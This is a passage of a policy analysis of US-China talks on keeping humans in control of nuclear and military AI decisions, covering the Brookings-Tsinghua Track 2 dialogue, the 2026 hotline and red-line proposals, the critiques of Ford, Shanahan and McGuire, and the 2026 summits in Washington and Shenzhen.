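### Did experts prepare the way for Lima?

No source places Gottemoeller in the dialogue that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run since October 2019. That dialogue is the best example of unofficial (Track 2) talks having influence on AI and nuclear weapons. The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Two of the American members, Colin Kahl and Jacquelyn Schneider, work at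 Stanford, as Gottemoeller does, but that is not evidence that she took part.

The participants described their methods at a public event in January 2025, recorded in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). In the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, explained that each country has a reason to cut corners if it believes the other doesn't understand these failures and will deploy unsafe systems. The memos showed that both teams understood the problem. Schneider, who designs war games, wrote scenarios in which an accident happened to a country that could have been either China or the United States, so nobody had to defend a national position. Later the teams mixed Chinese and American players. Even the first scenarios included AI and nuclear use, and Schneider found the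 participants willing to discuss it.

They also compiled glossaries of AI terms to show where the two countries used the same words differently, rather than to negotiate shared definitions. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* contains the American experts' definitions, and the Chinese team wrote a parallel set.

The teams reached agreement on nuclear weapons months before Biden and Xi did. In the spring of 2024, shortly before the official AI talks in Geneva, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported a "common understanding" that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. This is close to what the presidents affirmed that November. Kahl, who led the American team, said in January 2025 that its members were "proud" the two leaders had endorsed the principle, but he did not claim that the team had caused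 the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funds the dialogue, seemed to credit the glossary for it.

The dialogue was probably not decisive on the American side. The Pentagon had published its own pledge in 2022, while Kahl was its top policy official. He joined the dialogue later, so the idea may have passed from the government to the experts.

The dialogue could have made a difference in China, since Beijing had made no such commitment before Lima. Chinese experts had discussed the principle with Americans for years and could have assured officials that China would give up little by accepting it. The timing gives this theory only modest support. If The Washington Times is right that Beijing rejected the limit in Geneva in May 2024, the experts' existing agreement had not been enough to persuade it. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the 11th Round of the U.S.-China Dialogue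 on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records another meeting in Venice on 7 October, less than six weeks before Lima, but the timing is weak evidence that the meeting changed anyone's mind. Testimony from a Chinese official would be much stronger evidence, but none is public. The record therefore shows that the experts agreed before Xi did, but not whether they influenced his decision.

Xiao Qian has been part of the Tsinghua team from the start. At the January 2025 event, Xiao said that the dialogue had built understanding and trust among the experts, but that tension between the two countries had limited its progress. Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao wrote in 2026 that Track 2 can build expert consensus that may "eventually support official talks".

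### The proposals of September 2026

Two members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published new proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026, shortly before an expected meeting between Trump and Xi. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wrote the American contribution, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wrote the Chinese one. Gottemoeller was not an author, and nothing connects her to the work.

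The proposals address a danger that the Lima sentence leaves out. If one country's AI system broke into the other's nuclear command network, the country under attack might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the intrusion or the system had malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fallen under someone else's control. A defensive system could cause the same confusion if it responded automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistook the response for an attack.

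*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) summarises the two sets of recommendations. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes that AI should never independently decide to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, with further protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", which the dialogue still needs after seven years, so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy.

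As Baptista and Chen report them, neither Sisson's rule nor Jiang's red line on command systems would forbid a human-ordered cyberattack on nuclear command. They would remove one source of accidents, but the victim would still have trouble telling whether a person had approved the intrusion, and so whether the other country had broken the rule.

Jiang's answer to that uncertainty is a military hotline for AI incidents, through which one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The other government might not believe it, because a government that had attacked deliberately would have every reason to call the attack an accident. The call might also go unanswered. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the existing military hotline is much use, since Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon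 incident of February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to respond until the top leadership has settled on a position, which may take days. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's call for several days. After a mid-air collision in 2001, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer. Either delay would be far too long in the kind of emergency the AI hotline is meant for.

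The proposals overlap with Gottemoeller's ideas of discussing cyberattacks on nuclear command and setting up a risk reduction centre, which would serve some of the same purposes as Jiang's hotline. Her centre might meet Freeman's objection slightly better, because its staff would exchange routine messages all year and would already know the channel when a crisis began. They would still need Beijing's permission to say anything important. By mid-September neither government had publicly endorsed the Brookings–Tsinghua proposals.

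## Can the 2024 affirmation be built on?

The affirmation made in Lima in 2024 can probably be built on, but neither government has done much with it yet. During 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold an AI dialogue and to open a channel for AI incidents. After the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, an American official said they had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions more generally. Neither government is known to have repeated the Lima affirmation in these talks, or to have discussed with the other how it applies to nuclear command and control.

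### Was it too easy?

Christopher Ford thinks the 2024 affirmation can be built on. In 2020 he was carrying out the duties of under secretary of state for arms control, a post Gottemoeller once held. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) he writes that Biden and Xi "only addressed low-hanging fruit". Leaders guard the power to start a nuclear war more closely than any other, so they give up little by promising not to hand it to a computer.

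The exception he gives is Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built, apparently to launch its remaining missiles automatically if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet territory and the system lost contact with the general staff. Ford believes Russia still has it in service, but Russia was not a party to the Lima statement.

Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recall in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) that the agreement took "a year of grinding diplomacy". That answers the charge that it was easy to get, though a promise can be hard to negotiate without requiring either side to give anything up.

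Ford's own essay gives a better answer. He sees "some logic" in letting AI run nuclear strikes once an all-out war has begun, when a country is trying to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons before they are fired and speed matters most. He admits this would hardly be consistent with the 2024 statement. So the statement does rule out a use of AI that Ford, a former senior official, can imagine a military wanting.

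The 2024 affirmation is still not binding, and nobody can check compliance. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, calls the wider international consensus an agreement "in principle rather than in practice". In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he gives the example of the State Department's non-binding declaration on responsible military AI, launched in 2023. It originally included the longer American pledge on human control of nuclear weapons, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

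### The danger it leaves out

Shanahan nevertheless calls the 2024 agreement "an important beginning", though he complains that it draws attention away from the likelier problem of AI shaping what leaders believe is happening. American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing the forces. The Lima sentence covers the fourth, making the decision.

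The other functions depend on many systems. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 for nuclear command, control and communications, and ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. Image-recognition software in one of those networks could mistake a fuel truck for a missile launcher. If a language model then included the sighting in a summary, an analyst could rely on the summary and a nuclear planner could rely on the analyst. The planner may never learn that AI was involved. In a crisis there is little time to ask, and people under pressure tend to trust machines too much.

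Shanahan would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants militaries to trace how AI in conventional systems could affect nuclear decisions. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he thought AI's indirect influence "all but certain". He argued partly that language models were too unreliable for this work. They have improved a great deal since then, but that may not help much because people check a tool less when it is usually right.

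Ford is less worried about AI advice to presidents and thinks it could be an improvement. A president warned of an incoming attack may have a few minutes to choose from a short list of prepared strikes. Software might quickly work out a new option that spares certain targets, and estimate how many civilians that option would kill. A rule against all AI in nuclear decision support would prevent this use.

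His larger fear is conventional war. According to one press account he cites, operators of Project Maven, the Pentagon's target-identification program, approve as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. Software built to win a conventional battle may well pick out enemy command posts, and some of these may also control nuclear weapons. A country that loses such posts could conclude that a nuclear attack has begun and fire its missiles while it still can. This could happen even if humans approved every strike and made every nuclear decision, so both countries would have kept to the Lima sentence. That makes this criticism more serious than the one about low-hanging fruit.

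### Proposals to widen and deepen it

In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposes that the two countries persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons use, and promote it at the United Nations. Britain and France made their own pledges in 2022, so Russia is the one left to persuade, and it has a reason to refuse because of Perimeter, its semi-automatic nuclear retaliation system. Sun would also extend the principle to other strategic weapons, with unofficial talks to define which ones.

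To deepen the rule, experts would break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios down into steps, look for the risks AI adds at each, and agree on red lines. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic. A red line might, for example, let software flag a possible missile launch but require a person to check it against a second sensor before the warning goes to the president. (The example is only an illustration. Sun does not specify any.)

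This would be far more useful than the Lima sentence but much harder to negotiate, since each country would have to reveal something about how its system works. Sun concedes that such transparency is unlikely soon. He also advises against rushing into substantive military talks, which leaves it unclear who would agree on the red lines. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the newsletter aisafetychina reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also lists red lines for AI in nuclear command as a subject for cooperation. Cai adds that China would not accept a framework defined by the United States alone.

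Stokes and Remler would go directly to officials. They wanted Trump to reaffirm human control when he met Xi, then pass the subject to working-level experts who could settle what the commitment means in practice. They would also include conventional weapons, citing the risk that an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target or that two countries' autonomous drone ships collide. The CNAS proposal is the more direct way to get the procedure that the affirmation lacks, because a military would have to adopt anything scholars drafted.

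Perry World House began a project in November 2026 to find measures on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing might accept. So far it is a research programme. Its premise is that efforts to reduce nuclear risk could "piggyback" on concern about AI. The idea has some appeal for China, which has a much smaller nuclear arsenal than the United States but negotiates on AI as one of the two leading powers.

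Perry World House argues that an agreement could stay relevant for years despite rapid changes in AI, because the pace at which militaries absorb the technology matters more and is slow enough. That is probably right for nuclear forces but less convincing for conventional ones, since CNAS notes that American forces have already used AI in campaigns against Venezuela and Iran.

### The case against agreements with China

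Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg oppose the whole enterprise. Their article, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, where Trachtenberg works, and like him they rely on Colin Gray. They make three main arguments:

- AI is a general-purpose technology, so inspectors have nothing to count. The same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign on the same day.
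- China would cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to the terms.
- China is behind, so any agreement that slows both countries helps it catch up.

They would instead deny China advanced chips, cloud computing and the tools to make chips.

Erica Lonergan gives the best reply in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). She treats the dialogue and incident channel discussed in 2026 as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other. She doesn't consider them arms control because they would not restrain AI development or change the balance of power.

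Dodge and Hochberg do not discuss the 2024 affirmation. Their first argument applies strongly to it, because no inspector can confirm that a human controls China's nuclear decisions. Their other arguments apply less strongly. The rule does not slow anyone's AI research, and if China cheated, the United States would not lose an option it planned to use, because American policy already requires human control. CNAS similarly argues that because the United States has established its own principles for military AI in general, its diplomats can promote responsible behaviour without constraining American capabilities.

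The objection from Chris McGuire, the former White House official, is harder to answer because he supports the affirmation. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, he calls it "sensible and important" but says it is not a template for agreements that would constrain China's AI development. He thinks nuclear weapons are "likely a class of one", the only military field in which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

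McGuire believes Beijing sees AI safety talks as a way to obtain technology. He cites the Geneva talks, where China complained about chip controls and, he says, sent diplomats while Washington sent technical experts. He also points out that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis. Within nine months they had signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests, and China has never had such a scare. He would therefore confine talks to safety, refuse to negotiate over export controls, and tighten those controls. He estimates that this could extend the American lead in AI from 8 months to 18 or 24, and give Beijing a reason to bargain.

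Cai answers, in aisafetychina's summary, that the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become. The case of hidden missiles supports this, since a wider American lead in tracking them might bring China to talks but would also give it a reason to build more missiles. McGuire's plan may suit talks on dangerous commercial models better than talks on nuclear stability.

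### From Beijing to Washington

Official AI talks lapsed after Geneva. China raised AI when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but Stokes and Remler say the leaders did not discuss it in depth and nobody followed up. When Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but it did not publish an agenda. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the goal of the talks would be to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

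Bessent led for the United States. In September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, he met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. The two men had also led their countries' trade negotiations. The Americans proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the Washington summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, though with plans for an incident line. The next day, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had announced the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

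The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange due by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an "incident". The channel might cover a false missile warning caused by software, or it might cover only hacking and stolen models.

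The Chinese summary of the summit included the sentence "AI must be kept under human control". As Lonergan notes, this echoes the 2024 affirmation. But the new sentence is much vaguer, since it applies to all AI and makes no specific commitment about nuclear weapons.

No public account of the May or September talks mentions nuclear command. Officials may have raised it privately, but the announced subjects were general risks and benefits, misuse, and incidents. The known leaders of the talks were economic officials. Sun's idea of taking the human-control principle to the United Nations looks unlikely to win American support for now. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

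### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. In an interview the next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

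If Bessent's account is right, the understanding is wider than the Lima sentence because it covers conventional war. It is also looser, because a human can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, for instance by approving a list of targets that software has drawn up. Bessent described the scope first as "any military decisions" and then as "major" military actions. The first description would be hard to take literally. Ford notes that warships under missile attack can already switch their close-range guns to automatic, and neither navy is likely to stop doing this. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

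The 2024 affirmation does not yet refute McGuire's "class of one" claim. He doubted that the two countries would give up the military advantages of AI, and they give up very little by promising to keep a person involved in major operations. The timing also slightly supports his view. The US Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions three days before the leaders met, so pressure and dialogue can evidently coexist, though there is no sign that the pressure produced the promise.

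Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons at a separate meeting in Shenzhen on the same day. The White House had said Trump would raise nuclear reductions there (Hunnicutt and Ward, 2026, *Trump to raise nuclear-arms cuts with Putin, Xi on Thursday*). The three leaders made no commitment to cuts. They reaffirmed that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). AI is not among the subjects Croucher (2026) lists in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, a critical reading of the declaration.

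The day before, Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) had suggested that a fair standard for success would be a commitment by the leaders and clear directives to begin talks. The declaration contains the commitment, but no directives are public.

### Do the AI talks help with nuclear talks?

Gottemoeller does not appear to have commented publicly on any of the 2026 talks, so they can only be compared with her earlier proposals for a nuclear risk reduction centre and a conversation between the presidents about their nuclear forces.

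The AI talks are the most closely related to the affirmation. If officials used an incident channel regularly, the governments could later widen it to cover missile warnings or intrusions into nuclear command networks. Shanahan sees no need for a separate forum. He writes that countries could discuss AI in nuclear command within AI talks, arms control talks or broader talks between governments, depending on how relations stand. The two governments have already agreed to an AI dialogue, so it may be the easiest place to start.

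So far, though, the AI talks have not addressed her main aim, since nothing announced in them concerns the size, purpose or readiness of China's nuclear forces. They are also led by the officials who bargain over tariffs, which leaves them badly exposed to the other disputes she wants to keep out of nuclear talks. Beijing broke off the last arms control talks over Taiwan and could as easily break off these over chips.

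The nuclear dialogue promised in Shenzhen is closer to what she asked for, though it includes Russia. She objected to three-way talks because she thought the arsenals were too unequal, but that matters less when the subject is hotlines and launch notifications. If the three governments set a date, the dialogue would also be a natural place to discuss AI in early warning.
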